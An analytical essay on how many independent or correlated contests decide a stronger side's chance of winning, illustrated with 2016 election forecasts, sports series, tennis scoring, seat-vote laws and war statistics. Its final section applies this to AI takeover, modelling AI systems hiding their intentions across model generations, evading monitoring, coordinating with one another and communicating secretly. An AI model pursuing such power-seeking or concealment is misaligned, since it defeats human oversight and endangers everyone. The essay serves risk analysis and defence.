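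Kaniovski pointed out in 2010 that the voters' ability and the correlation between pairs of voters aren't enough to determine how accurate the majority is, as the two models above illustrate. He calculated the highest and lowest accuracy possible for given values of the two. Pivato showed in 2017 that large electorates remain reliable if the average covariance between voters shrinks as their number grows. This can happen when people influence only those near them, which corresponds to the case of the separate theatres.

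Braha and de Aguiar's simulations support the point about reach. Networks with a few very well-connected voters had stronger correlations and less accurate majorities than networks in which people mostly consulted their neighbours. By analogy, an army's fronts would share more luck if they all depended on one headquarters or supply depot than if they supplied themselves.

### When some battles matter more

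Unequal importance also reduces the number of battles that count. Give each battle a weight w, with all the weights adding up to 1, and let the side with more than half of the weight win the war. If the battles are independent, the variance of the weight a side wins is p(1−p) times the sum of the squared weights, so

effective number of battles = 1/Σw²

With n equal weights, the effective number is n. In the earlier game with one front worth 3 points and four worth 1 each, the weights are 3/7 and 1/7, so the effective number is 49/13, or about 3.8.

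If one front has 51% of the weight and 49 others have 1% each, the formula again gives 3.8. But whoever wins the large front wins the war, so the true number is one. The formula works well when there are many fronts and none is very large. In other cases it is safer to calculate the effective exponent directly, as r times the sum of each front's chance of being pivotal when the sides are equal. That sum is 1.375 for the five-front game, slightly below the 1.5 for three equal battles. It is 1 whenever a single front outweighs all the others combined.

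Correlation and unequal weights combine into one formula:

effective number of battles = 1 / (ρ + (1−ρ)Σw²)

The US presidential election gives the 50 states and the District of Columbia very unequal numbers of electoral votes. With the 2016 numbers, and ignoring the split votes of Maine and Nebraska, these 51 contests are equivalent to about 28 equal ones. A correlation of 0.1 between the contests would reduce that number to fewer than eight.

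### The 2016 presidential forecasts

Before the 2016 election, several organisations used state polls to estimate the probability that Hillary Clinton would beat Donald Trump. Their estimates ranged from 71% to over 99%, according to a review of the election by AAPOR, the American pollsters' professional association. The table lists five of them, taken from the forecasters' pages and an account by the publisher UC Press.

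| Forecaster | Clinton's chance |
|---|---|
| Princeton Election Consortium | 99% |
| HuffPost | 98% |
| Daily Kos | 88% |
| New York Times | 85% |
| FiveThirtyEight | 71% |

The forecasters largely agreed about who was ahead and by how much, but disagreed about how likely the polls were to be wrong in many states at once.

Sam Wang, who ran the Princeton forecast, explained its method two days before the vote in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* (Wang, 2016). The model calculated each candidate's chances in every state and combined them as if the states were independent. It then calculated that all the polls would have to move 2.6 percentage points in the same direction to produce a tie. Finally, it compared that margin with the likely size of an error shared by all the polls.

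Wang had set the likely shared error at less than one point. He acknowledged that 1.1 points would be more reasonable and would lower Clinton's chance to 95%. If the shared error is raised to four points, his error curve and the same lead give her a 72% chance, almost exactly FiveThirtyEight's figure. This one assumption can therefore explain nearly all of the gap between the two forecasts.

Wang also considered a five-point error in all the state polls but wrote that he saw no precedent for one that hurt the front-runner. Nautilus objects that polls for the Brexit referendum, held earlier that year, shared a four-point error.

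Drew Linzer, who built the Daily Kos model, reviewed the polling errors of 2016 in Votamatic's *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?*. Trump won the election, taking Florida, North Carolina, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan, where polling averages had put Clinton ahead by between two and seven points. Across all the states, his margin was on average five points better than Linzer's averages had shown. In earlier elections the errors had typically favoured each candidate in some states, but in 2016 nearly all of them favoured Trump.

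FiveThirtyEight's state forecasts show how much independence matters. They gave Trump a 21% chance in Michigan, 23% in Pennsylvania and 16.5% in Wisconsin, according to *Epic Fail?* in the statistics magazine Chance. If the three states were independent, he would win all of them in about one election in 125. If their results were as closely linked as these figures allow, he would win all three in about one in six. FiveThirtyEight's model assumed that the states' results were correlated.

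Nate Silver, its editor, had defended this approach before the vote. Fortune (2016) quotes him as warning that failing to understand how risks are correlated had contributed to the financial crisis of 2007–08. Afterwards he told the radio programme On the Media that the model had accounted for the chance that if the polls were wrong in Michigan, they would also be wrong in similar states such as Wisconsin and Pennsylvania.

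The other forecasters admitted fault to different degrees. In a December post for the Princeton Election Consortium, Wang wrote "The mistake was mine" and explained that he had set the shared error too low because he had thought it a minor parameter. He planned to report margins instead of probabilities. Natalie Jackson of HuffPost blamed the polls rather than the structure of her model, but agreed that Silver had been right that errors could all point the same way. Linzer maintained that no reasonable model based on polls could have predicted a Trump victory, though he thought most forecasts, including his own, should have allowed for more uncertainty about undecided voters.

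A single election can't show that 71% was a better estimate than 85%, since both made Clinton the favourite. The pattern of state errors is stronger evidence, because independent errors would almost never line up so well. But even a model that allows for correlation can misjudge its strength. In *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast* (2020), the statistician Andrew Gelman argued that FiveThirtyEight's new model linked some states too weakly. It should have treated a Trump win in California, for instance, as a sign of a national swing, not an isolated fluke. He noted that a correlation calculated from all of a model's simulations mostly reflects ordinary results and can hide such problems in the extreme ones.

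### Shared luck and ignorance

Polling errors make forecasts uncertain, but they add no luck to the election itself. If every voter had already decided, the winner would have been settled and only the forecasters would have been uncertain. Some of the uncertainty in 2016 was probably in the election itself, since Linzer reports that as many as 12% of voters were uncommitted going into election day, and late news could have moved many of them in the same direction. Forecasters could not separate the two kinds of uncertainty using the polls alone.

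The same confusion can arise in war. Suppose two armies will fight 101 independent lottery battles, and an observer's estimate of their power ratio is typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. The contest has an effective exponent of 8, but if we plot the observer's forecast against the estimated ratio, the exponent is only about 3.5. With 1,001 battles, the contest's exponent rises to 25, while the forecast's rises only to 3.9. The observer's error affects the forecast for every battle, so it limits the forecast's exponent much as bad weather across every battle would limit the stronger army's advantage.

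A probability V that applies to every battle may be uncertain because chance has yet to set it, or because the observer doesn't know its value. The mathematics can be the same in both cases. An observer can't tell them apart from the results of one war, but could by refighting the war repeatedly with the same forces. The same side would win nearly every time if V were fixed but unknown, whereas the winner would vary if the battles shared a source of luck such as the weather.

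Better intelligence about the two armies can correct ignorance, but it can't remove luck that has yet to occur. The difference also matters when one side is growing stronger and its forecast chance of victory rises gradually with its power. If the forecast is gradual only because of ignorance, that side will still go from likely defeat to likely victory over a narrow range of power, but the observer doesn't know where that range is. Shared luck, by contrast, makes the actual chance of victory rise gradually.

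## What sport, elections and war show

Sport is a good place to check how much a difference in strength affects the odds of winning a single game, and how much a series adds to the stronger side's chances. The same teams meet repeatedly, often within days, and bookmakers publish odds before every game, whereas nobody can refight a war with the same armies to see whether the result would change.

### Games and series

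*How often does the best team win?* (Lopez, Matthews and Baumer, 2017) uses about ten seasons of betting odds to estimate the strength of every team in the four big North American leagues. Its model is essentially the ratio form on a logarithmic scale, with an adjustment for home advantage. Lopez and his colleagues paired teams at random and calculated how often the better one would win on neutral ground. The second column below gives their median for each league, and the other two apply the majority formula to it.

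| League | Better team wins one game | Better team wins a best-of-seven | Games needed to match basketball's best-of-seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball (NBA) | 67% | 83% | 7 |
| American football (NFL) | 64% | 78% | 11 |
| Ice hockey (NHL) | 57% | 65% | about 45 |
| Baseball (MLB) | 56% | 63% | about 65 |

Lopez and colleagues simulated whole knockout tournaments and found that baseball would need series of about 75 games to reward the stronger teams as reliably as basketball's playoffs do. The simple formula gives about 65, which is close given that it ignores home advantage and treats every pair of teams as the median pair. Lopez and colleagues also found that football's single-game playoffs favour the better teams about as much as the far longer series in baseball and hockey do. As the table shows, this is because the better team wins a little under two thirds of the time in either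 a single football game or a best-of-seven baseball series.

These simulations assume that games are independent, so they can't confirm that real games are. They also don't reveal a game's decisiveness exponent, because Lopez and colleagues inferred each team's strength from its odds of winning. A wide spread of odds in basketball could mean that the sport rewards a given difference in ability more than baseball does, or that its teams differ more in ability. Both are plausible, because a basketball game has far more scoring chances than a hockey game, so more luck averages out, and a single star matters more on a team with only five players on the court.

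Long seasons make up for unpredictable games in the same way. According to *Randomness in Competitions* (2012), the weaker team wins 44% of baseball games and 37% of football games, but baseball teams play 162 games in a season and football teams then played 16. In both sports, the strongest team finishes with the best record about 30% of the time. In basketball, where upsets are as rare as in football but the season has about 80 games, the strongest team does so 45% of the time. It still falls short more often than not, because it has to finish ahead of 29 other teams, some of them nearly as good.

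### From a point to a match

In tennis, points decide games, games decide sets and sets decide the match. Suppose a player wins each point with probability p, the opponent wins it with probability q = 1 − p, and serving gives no advantage. To win a game, a player needs at least four points and a lead of two. The player wins before the score reaches three points each with probability p⁴(1 + 4q + 10q²). The score reaches three each with probability 20p³q³. From there the game is a tug of war that ends when one player leads by two, and the player wins it with probability p²/(p² + q²). Similar calculations for sets (first to six games, with a lead of two or a tie-break) and matches give the figures below.

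| Contest | Chance at 51% of points | Chance at 55% of points | Effective exponent if points are lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 52.5% | 62% | 2.5 |
| Set | 57% | 82% | 7 |
| Best-of-three match | 61% | 91% | 11 |
| Best-of-five match | 63% | 95% | 13 |

A best-of-three tennis match between equals lasts about 165 points on average. If the match simply went to whoever won more of those 165 points, the effective exponent would be about 10, so scoring by games and sets sharpens the odds about as much as counting points would. The two methods also usually give the same winner in practice. *Incentives in Best of N Contests* found that the loser had won more points than the winner in only about 4.5% of more than 61,000 professional matches.

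The extra sets in men's Grand Slam matches seem to help the best players. *Variance and Match Length in Tennis* reports that from 2004 to 2022, Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic won 61 of 72 Grand Slam tournaments, which use best-of-five matches, but only 100 of 163 Masters tournaments, which use best-of-three. The difference in format alone could produce a gap of this size. A player who wins 82% of sets against every opponent has a 53% chance of winning seven best-of-three matches in a row, and a 73% chance of winning seven best-of-five matches. But top players may also try harder at the biggest tournaments, and title counts can't separate the two explanations.

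Malueg and Yates (2010), in *Testing Contest Theory*, used betting odds to pick out professional best-of-three tennis matches between equally skilled players. If each set were an independent coin toss, half of these matches would go to a third set. In theory, if players have a reason to save effort, fewer should, because the loser of the first set is discouraged and tries less hard in the second. Any third set should be an even contest, since each player has won one set. Malueg and Yates found both patterns.

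However, the same patterns would appear if nobody eased off and one player was in better form that day. That player would tend to win the first two sets, and a split would not show who was playing better, so the third set would again be even. *Best-of-Three Contests* points out that sports studies of this kind usually observe results and not effort. They are therefore weaker evidence of discouragement than the laboratory contests, which recorded what each player spent. Under either explanation, tennis sets are not quite independent, even between equally good players.

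### Votes and seats

Legislative elections add up votes within each district, then add up the results across districts. In the early twentieth century, British observers noticed that the ratio of two parties' seats was roughly the cube of the ratio of their votes. Under this "cube law", a party with 51% of the votes wins 53% of the seats, and one with 55% wins 65%. The law is the ratio form with an exponent of 3, but it gives a share of seats instead of a probability.

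An exponent of 3 is surprisingly low for contests with so many participants. If 50,000 people voted in each district and each independently backed the leading party with probability 0.51, that party would win practically every seat, and the effective exponent in each district would be nearly 180. Real districts don't behave like this because people in the same district have a lot in common. Some districts are safe for one party and some for the other, so a small national lead changes the result only in those that were nearly tied.

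The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Alan Stuart explained the cube law along these lines in 1950. If a party's support across districts follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, roughly 3% of districts lie within any one-point band near the middle, so a one-point swing moves about 3% of the seats. A country with fewer close districts should have a lower exponent. The political scientist Edward Tufte reported in 1973 that the exponent did vary between countries and over time, and that it was well below 3 in some American elections.

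Later versions of the formula let the exponent vary and add a constant for bias, which shifts the point of even odds as a defender's advantage does in a battle. Bias can decide who governs, as in Britain in 1951, when Labour won more votes than the Conservatives but fewer seats. Without bias, the party with more votes nearly always wins a majority of seats, so most of the uncertainty about who will govern comes from swings that affect the whole country, like the shared polling errors of 2016.

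### How steep is a battle?

War is harder to study because the sides rarely meet twice on the same terms. *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation* (Hwang, 2009) contains one of the few attempts to estimate the decisiveness exponent from battle records. The estimate was 0.70 (standard error 0.12) for 315 seventeenth-century European battles, in which armies averaged about 21,000 soldiers, and 3.42 (standard error 0.68) for 188 observations from the Second World War.

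At 0.70, strength counts for even less than in a lottery. An army of 31,000 facing 21,000 would win 57% of the time, and one twice its opponent's size would win 62%. At 3.42, an army twice its opponent's size would win 91% of the time. Hwang's models also accounted for which armies were fighting and, in the earlier period, which war they were in. The models identified the winner correctly in 68% of the seventeenth-century battles and 84% of the later ones, compared with half for random guessing.

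The two datasets measure power differently, so comparing them doesn't establish that modern battles are more decisive. The seventeenth-century figures are headcounts. The Second World War figures, from T. N. Dupuy, the historian whose curves Hirshleifer cited, are ratios of "combat power", which includes more than numbers. Dupuy concluded from 81 engagements in 1943 and 1944 that German troops consistently fought more effectively than the Allies, and he also stressed morale and leadership. The political scientist Stephen Biddle has argued that how an army uses its forces can make numbers almost irrelevant. Headcounts leave out all of these factors, and a poor measure of power makes the odds of victory seem to depend less on power than they do.

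But mismeasurement is probably not the whole explanation. It could reduce an exponent of 3.42 to 0.70 only if the ratio of headcounts typically differed from the ratio of real fighting power by a factor of about nine, which seems too much for European armies of the same century with similar weapons. Seventeenth-century commanders could also often avoid a battle they expected to lose, so an outnumbered army that did fight may have had better ground or better troops.

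Hwang also tested whether the odds depend on the ratio of forces or on the difference, using a formula with a parameter that is 0 for the difference form and 1 for the ratio form. For the seventeenth-century battles the estimate was 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22, which clearly favours the ratio form. Hirshleifer's observation that being slightly stronger than the enemy gives an enormous advantage fits only the Second World War data, where the exponent is high. Those data contain only ratios, so Hwang could not test the difference form on them.

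### Wars look flatter than battles

If a war consisted of 101 independent battles, each with an exponent of 0.70, and the side that won the most battles won the war, the war's effective exponent would be about 5.6. A side with twice its opponent's power would win more than 99% of wars. If each battle's exponent were 3.42, a 10% advantage in power would be enough to win about 95% of wars.

Actual wars are far less predictable than this. The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft compiled the results of "asymmetric" conflicts, those between very unequal sides, from 1800 to 2003. The strong side had on average ten times its opponent's power, measured by armed forces and population, but the weak side still won nearly 29% of the time, according to Nieman Watchdog. A single contest with a tenfold advantage would give this result if its exponent were only about 0.4. The table compares the odds these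 exponents imply.

| Contest | Exponent | Stronger side's chance at 2:1 | At 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric conflicts, 1800–2003 | 0.4 | 57% | 71% |
| One seventeenth-century battle | 0.70 | 62% | 83% |
| One Second World War battle | 3.42 | 91% | over 99.9% |
| Most of 101 independent seventeenth-century battles | 5.6 | 99% | almost 100% |

The 0.4 is a crude estimate because it treats every conflict as if it had the average power ratio, but no reasonable adjustment would bring it near 5.6.

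*How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) explains weak sides' victories by strategy. It argues that power decides the outcome when both sides fight in the same way, whether with regular armies or with guerrilla methods and attacks on civilians, but counts for much less when one side fights directly and the other avoids direct battle. According to a French Ministry of Defence summary (2013) of Arreguín-Toft's later book, the strong side won 76.8% of 151 conflicts in which both sides fought in the same way, but only 36.4% of 22 in which they fought differently.

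The contrast is striking, but with only 22 conflicts, the strong side's true success rate in such conflicts could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 57%. The sides also choose their strategies, so a weak side may avoid battle mainly where terrain or popular support already favours it. More importantly, strategy explains little of why the odds of victory rise so slowly with strength overall. Even when both sides fought in the same way, the strong side's 76.8% success rate at ten to one corresponds to an exponent of only about 0.5.

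Other data show a weak link between power and results. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) found that the standard measure of relative power in international relations was barely better than random guessing at predicting the outcomes of militarised disputes. The measure combines figures such as military personnel, military spending, population and steel production. Many militarised disputes involve threats or shows of force and never become wars.

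*Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) uses data on armed conflicts in 161 countries since 1948, and gives two inconsistent estimates of how much military spending helps. The introduction links a 0.52% rise in the probability of victory to 12% more spending, but the detailed results link the same rise to only 1% more. If countries in the data won about half of their conflicts, the first figure implies an exponent of about 0.1 and the second an exponent of about 1, neither of which is steeper than a lottery.

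The evidence is mixed. *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (Henderson and Bayer, 2018) found that in wars between states, the side with greater military capabilities was more likely to win, even against a wealthier or more democratic opponent. Power seems to matter more in these wars than in the wider set of disputes and civil conflicts.

### Why the curve is so flat

Part of the answer is that the usual measures of power are poor. Carroll and Kenkel fed the data behind the standard index into machine-learning models and produced a score that predicts disputes about ten times better. The index had lost useful information by combining the data in fixed proportions. The new score is not a pure measure of power, since Carroll and Kenkel designed it to predict outcomes, but it shows that some of what looked like luck was due to poor measurement.

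*Modeling "Effectiveness" in International Relations* infers each state's ability from its record of wins and losses, without using any material measures. It uses the same kind of model that statisticians use to rank sports teams, but there is less data for war than for sport, because a baseball team plays 162 games a year and most states fight few wars.

Bad measurement can't explain everything, however. If the truly stronger side always won, as it almost always would in a war of many independent battles, then the side with about a tenth of the soldiers and people was the stronger one in 29% of Arreguín-Toft's conflicts. For measurement error alone to produce that result, the measured power ratio would typically have to be wrong by a factor of about 60.

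Causes that affect every battle, such as an army's doctrine, commanders, allies and supplies, could undo much of the advantage the stronger side gains from fighting many battles. But if battles share luck that favours neither side in advance, it can at most reduce the odds of winning the war to about those of winning one battle. At ten to one, the stronger side would win a single seventeenth-century battle 83% of the time (if the estimate holds at such lopsided ratios), compared with 71% for the asymmetric conflicts. Something other than shared luck must therefore explain why the stronger side appears to do even worse in these conflicts than in a single battle.

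Selection is a plausible explanation. Leagues schedule games between strong and weak teams whether or not the weak team expects to win, but a government that expects to lose a war can often make concessions instead. The weak sides that do fight are therefore more likely to have advantages that nobody measured. Benmelech and Monteiro say that, for a similar reason, their own estimate of how much military spending improves the chance of victory is probably too low. Their data leave out wars that a military build-up prevented, so the remaining cases are those where the build-up made less difference. Rivals may also respond by spending more, which hides some of the benefit.

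If selection affects which wars are fought, the weaker of two randomly chosen countries would face worse odds than the record suggests. Weak sides won 29% of the time, but a state with a tenth of its neighbour's power and no hidden advantage would probably win much less often.

Unequal stakes can flatten the curve too. A weak side may be fighting for its survival, while a strong one has interests elsewhere and may withdraw if the war becomes too long and costly. The outcome depends on the power each side commits, but the statistics mostly measure the power it has. If a country with ten times its opponent's power commits only a quarter of it against an opponent that commits everything, the effective ratio is 2.5 to 1. A single lottery battle at that ratio gives the larger country a 71% chance of winning, the same as in Arreguín-Toft's data.

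The length of these wars fits this explanation. Conflicts in which the two sides used opposite strategies lasted longer, and the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences describes how expense and political pressure at home build up during a long war, even if the strong side is not losing battles. The weak side can lose most of the battles in such a war and still win if it survives until its opponent gives up. This may also help explain why strong sides won nearly nine in ten asymmetric conflicts in the first half of the nineteenth century but only about half of those since 1950, though changes in strategy could have had the same effect.

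However, unequal stakes help the weaker side only if many battles are close or costly. In 101 independent lottery battles, a stronger side that committed just 2.5 times as much as the weaker side would still be almost certain to win the majority. The weaker side has a much better chance if the stronger side abandons the war early or if the same conditions affect every battle.

### Wars that stop early

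Many wars end after too few battles for luck to average out. In Benmelech and Monteiro's data, only about 30% of conflicts have a clear victor. The others can't show directly how power affects the chance of winning, but leaving them out may distort the results, since a settlement can reflect the balance of power even when neither side wins.

Keisuke Nakao has modelled how the prospect of a settlement affects the number of battles. In *Simultaneous Battles and Sequential Battles in Bargaining Models of War* (2024), Nakao observes that theorists have usually treated war as a single lottery, as battles in several places at once, or as a sequence of battles. Nakao found no model that fully combined the last two, although real wars combine them, as the American advance across the Pacific did in the Second World War.

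The article compares two simple cases. In both, an aggressor wants gains at sea and on land but doesn't know how much the defender would suffer from fighting. In a "parallel" war, the aggressor issues one ultimatum, and if the defender rejects it, the sea and land battles take place together. In a "series" war, the aggressor must win at sea before it can invade. It issues one ultimatum before the sea battle and, if it wins that battle, another before the land battle.

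When the two battles are about equally damaging, Nakao found that the series war is more likely to break out, even though the aggressor has to win at sea before it can try for the land. If the defender rejects a generous first offer, the aggressor learns that the defender is determined and that a later settlement will require larger concessions. This makes a generous offer less attractive, so the aggressor demands more at the start and runs a greater risk of war.

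With the numbers from one of Nakao's examples, war breaks out 49% of the time in the series version and 44.5% of the time in the parallel version. In the series version, the aggressor has a 40% chance of winning at sea, and if it does, about 60% of the defenders who fought at sea then accept its terms. Only about one war in six reaches the land battle, so there is usually no second battle to average out the luck.

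Nakao assumes that the two battles are independent but notes that, in practice, events in one theatre can influence another. Commanders choose where and when to fight, and they often can't foresee how a war will escalate. So a war has no fixed list of battles, unlike a baseball series, which has a fixed number of games.

### Attrition and decisive battles

Historians also debate whether single battles decide wars, and Cathal Nolan argues in *The Allure of Battle* (2017) that they rarely do. In Nolan's account, wars between major powers have mostly been won by attrition, as the side with more people, money and industry wore the other down, and the search for one decisive victory has misled generals and governments. In 216 BC, for example, Hannibal destroyed a much larger Roman army at Cannae, but Rome raised new armies and won the war 15 years later. Germany and Japan won big victories early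 in the Second World War, then lost to opponents that could replace their losses.

If Nolan is right, long wars between major powers should come closest to the steep curve that many battles produce, because luck has time to average out and both sides commit most of what they have. Henderson and Bayer's result for wars between states fits this, and so do both world wars, in which the side with greater resources eventually won. But two wars are a small sample, and attrition does not always favour that side. In Vietnam, it wore down American willingness to fight long before American resources ran out.

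A single battle seems to have decided some wars. In 1866, Prussia and Austria each sent more than 200,000 men, including allies, to Königgrätz in Bohemia. The Austrians held their ground until a second Prussian army arrived in the early afternoon and broke their flank. Austria agreed to an armistice within a month. It still had troops and territory, so the battle was decisive partly because the Austrian government chose to accept limited losses instead of fighting on as Rome did after its defeat at Cannae.

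The last battle of a war may not have decided it. Waterloo ended Napoleon's final campaign in 1815, but large Austrian and Russian armies were already on their way to France. If Napoleon had won, he would probably have had to beat them too, with fewer men and little prospect of replacing his losses. Waterloo may not have been pivotal in the sense used for majority contests, because the coalition could have lost it and still won the war. A Prussian defeat at Königgrätz, by contrast, might well have changed the outcome of the Austro-Prussian War.

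## Would an AI takeover be many contests or one?

An attempt by AI systems to take over could last an afternoon or several years. Either way, it could involve thousands of struggles over computers, weapons, money and public opinion, or just one of these could decide the outcome. How steeply the AI systems' odds of winning would rise with their power depends on how many of the struggles could change the outcome and how much the same chance events would affect many of them at once.

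An attempt is everything a group of AI systems does in one bid for power, and it may contain one battle or a thousand. The more battles it contains, the more likely the stronger side is to win, provided that luck in one battle is independent of luck in the others. If AI systems can make several attempts, they have more chances to succeed, because humanity has to survive every attempt.

Suppose AI systems with half of humanity's power make ten independent attempts and lose nothing when they fail. If each attempt is a single lottery battle, they have a one-in-three chance each time and a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt instead requires winning most of 101 independent lottery battles, their chance of succeeding at least once is about 0.3%.

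### The possible battles

AI systems trying to take over might have to break through cyber defences, keep control of the data centres they run on, and defeat or disable armed forces. They might also have to persuade many people, win over governments and companies, and get other AI systems to join them or stand aside.

Half a dozen broad struggles like these wouldn't sharpen the odds much, even if they were independent. A contest decided by a majority of seven equal lottery battles has an effective exponent of only 2.2. Most of the sharpening would have to come from smaller battles inside each struggle, such as thousands of separate attempts to break into computer networks. If each of the seven were decided by a majority of 101 independent lottery battles, the exponent would be about 18.

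The struggles are also unlikely to matter equally. AI systems need computers to run on, so losing every data centre would end a takeover attempt whatever else they had won. The allegiance of other AI systems could be as important. If those systems ran the cyber defences and the weapons, winning them over would settle several struggles at once.

Researchers could test whether luck is correlated across battles by repeating an exercise many times with the same attackers and defenders. It would be correlated if the attackers did unusually well at tricking staff in the same runs in which they did unusually well against the network defences.

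Weaker evidence could come from how people build their defences. Battles are more likely to be separate if different teams designed the defences and each defence keeps working when another fails. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak says he expects AI systems to become dangerous at hacking and at designing biological weapons at different times. That would suggest these are different skills, but a single faulty monitoring program could still leave both kinds of attack undetected.

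### Which side can afford to lose a battle

While a takeover attempt is still secret, the AI systems, rather than their opponents, may have to win every battle. In the discussion below his review, Barak doubts that AI systems could hide their intentions perfectly through many generations of models while failing at other tasks. If each of ten generations independently had a 90% chance of avoiding detection, the chance that all ten would avoid it is only about 35%.

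One commenter pointed out that AI systems above some level of ability might hide reliably, so people would catch only weaker ones. Secrecy would then depend mainly on whether monitoring works against capable systems. If it doesn't, people would be little more likely to detect ten generations of such systems than one.

Once an attempt is in the open, humanity may be the side that has to win every battle. An engineered pathogen, a seizure of nuclear weapons or the sabotage of food supplies might each be enough to defeat humanity, so it would have to stop them all. Suppose the AI systems must first complete five secret steps, each with an 80% chance of success. They can then try five open attacks, each with a 20% chance of success, and need only one to succeed. They would complete all the secret steps 33% of the time and, having done so, would win 67% of the time, for an overall chance of 22%.

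The mathematics of such contests implies that neither phase would have a steep curve, however many battles it contained. The odds would sharpen only if both sides could lose many battles and keep fighting, as the major powers did in the world wars. AI systems might be able to keep fighting if they had copies in many countries, and humanity might if its essential services could run without AI.

### The case for many contests

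People who doubt that any AI system will gain a decisive strategic advantage often point to how power is distributed today. Wealth, company revenue and military strength are all very unequal, yet a single person, company or country rarely has as much as 80% of the total. If power among AI systems followed the same pattern, a system that tried to take over would face many others of comparable strength.

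AI systems might combine against humanity instead of competing with each other. The sceptics reply that AI systems' ability to coordinate would probably improve gradually, so people would see power becoming concentrated and could respond. They add that AI systems might gain more through trade and law than through war. But the distribution of power among species doesn't follow the pattern the sceptics cite, because humans hold nearly all of it.

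Barak argues that there would be many contests because change will be gradual. AI systems have a different mix of skills from humans, so they will overtake people at different times in different tasks, and no single moment will separate human-level AI from superhuman AI. As AI systems improve, the people who use them for defence and for research on controlling AI will become more capable too. Barak also expects increasingly large accidents long before AI systems could kill everyone, which would give people several chances to fix the problem.

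Humanity could also lose control without any attempt to seize it. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive catastrophe with an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until it can no longer recover. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on human work and cooperation. As AI replaces both, people could lose influence.

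A loss of control like this would consist of a huge number of small contests, such as each decision to replace an employee or an adviser with AI. Having many contests doesn't protect humans if the same economic pressure favors AI in each one. For example, if AI has a 55% chance of winning each of 1,001 independent decisions, it wins the majority more than 99.9% of the time.

### The case for one decisive event

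In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide the development of AI into two periods. At first, AI systems are too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing the systems' goals. Later, they would succeed if they tried, so they must never try. Any method for making AI safe has to be developed in the first period and still work in the second.

In reply to Barak, Yudkowsky defined the gap as the difference between failures that people can learn from and failures that kill them. He argued that safety methods must still carry over from one to the other, even if progress is gradual. He and Soares compare the problem to making a colleague, Bob, the pretend dictator of a town to see whether they could trust him as the real dictator of a country. Bob may behave well in the town only because the townspeople can still stop him.

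Barak answered that there would be many Bobs, and that they would take on real responsibilities in stages, first running a town and then a province. He thought it very unlikely that all of them would appear perfectly helpful until the day they could take over.

Yudkowsky's argument is about whole takeover attempts, so it doesn't depend on how many battles each one contains. Even if the first attempt that could succeed involved a thousand battles, humanity would have no chance to learn from losing it. But the number of battles affects how quickly a successful takeover would go from unlikely to likely. Suppose AI systems' power relative to humanity doubles every year. If an attempt is one lottery battle, their chance of success takes more than six years to rise from 10% to 90%. If they must win a majority of 101 independent lottery battles, the same rise takes about nine months.

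A takeover attempt might also depend on a single capability, such as a pathogen with no cure, a way into nearly every computer, or an extraordinary talent for manipulation. If that capability outweighs everything else, the takeover is a single-draw contest. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons when only one country has them.

Nobody knows whether such a capability exists, or how powerful an AI system would have to be to find it. This uncertainty comes partly from our ignorance of fixed facts rather than from chance. If physics rules out a weapon, for example, ten AI systems looking for it would all fail.

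### A decisive lead without a sudden jump

A common argument is that if AI improves gradually, no one will gain a decisive strategic advantage, because every leader will have rivals close behind. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, disagreed. He assumed that AI would change the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster, and still put the chance that one project or AI system would become able to take over at 30% or higher.

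Kokotajlo rated countries' ability to make war on the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of winning. He suggested that the Axis powers in 1941 were about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which would have given them a 15% chance. The Elo formula is the ratio form with strength on a logarithmic scale. It gives the odds of a whole war directly, so it doesn't show how many battles produced them.

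He then compared countries across time. By his estimate, Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910, and new warships had repeatedly made older fleets useless within about a decade. If a 30-year lead was enough to conquer the world in the industrial era, a lead of four months to three years might be enough when progress is 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo thought a company could build such a lead by keeping its discoveries secret while still using everyone else's.

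He later withdrew this last step because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a company needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead. If 90% of its new ideas come from public research, its rivals speed up almost as much as it does, and its lead in time shrinks. He still believed a short lead could be decisive and that leads of this length were already common.

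A large technological lead would make the number of battles less important, because it would improve the leader's chances in all of them. A fleet that wins 99% of its battles would probably win even a war decided by a single battle. The number of battles matters most when the sides are closely matched, which is the situation Kokotajlo's critics expected.

### Four kinds of decisive advantage

*On first critical tries in AI alignment*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage. They differ in how many AI systems would have to seek power and whether those systems would have to work together.

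| Kind | What would have to happen | Closest type of contest |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI system tries to take over | A single draw |
| Coordination | A group of AI systems all try, and work together | One draw if they think alike; otherwise every member must join |
| Short-term correlation | Many AI systems seek power at about the same time, without coordinating | One draw if the same event sets them all off |
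| Long-term correlation | Many AI systems seek power over a long period, without coordinating | Many battles, with time to recover between them |

The definitions already assume that an attempt would succeed, so the remaining uncertainty is whether the AI systems would choose to make one. That could depend on one chance event or on many. Suppose a takeover needs ten AI systems, each with a 50% chance of being willing. If their choices are independent, all ten are willing about once in a thousand cases. But if one flaw in their training determines every choice, all ten are willing half the time.

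Carlsmith thinks people can and should keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single AI system, so that none gains a unilateral advantage. But this may require other AI systems, for example to defend against a superhuman hacker. If those defenders could all join the attacker, the group would have a coordination advantage. People could make this less likely by relying more on defences that don't need AI agents and by preventing AI systems from communicating secretly.

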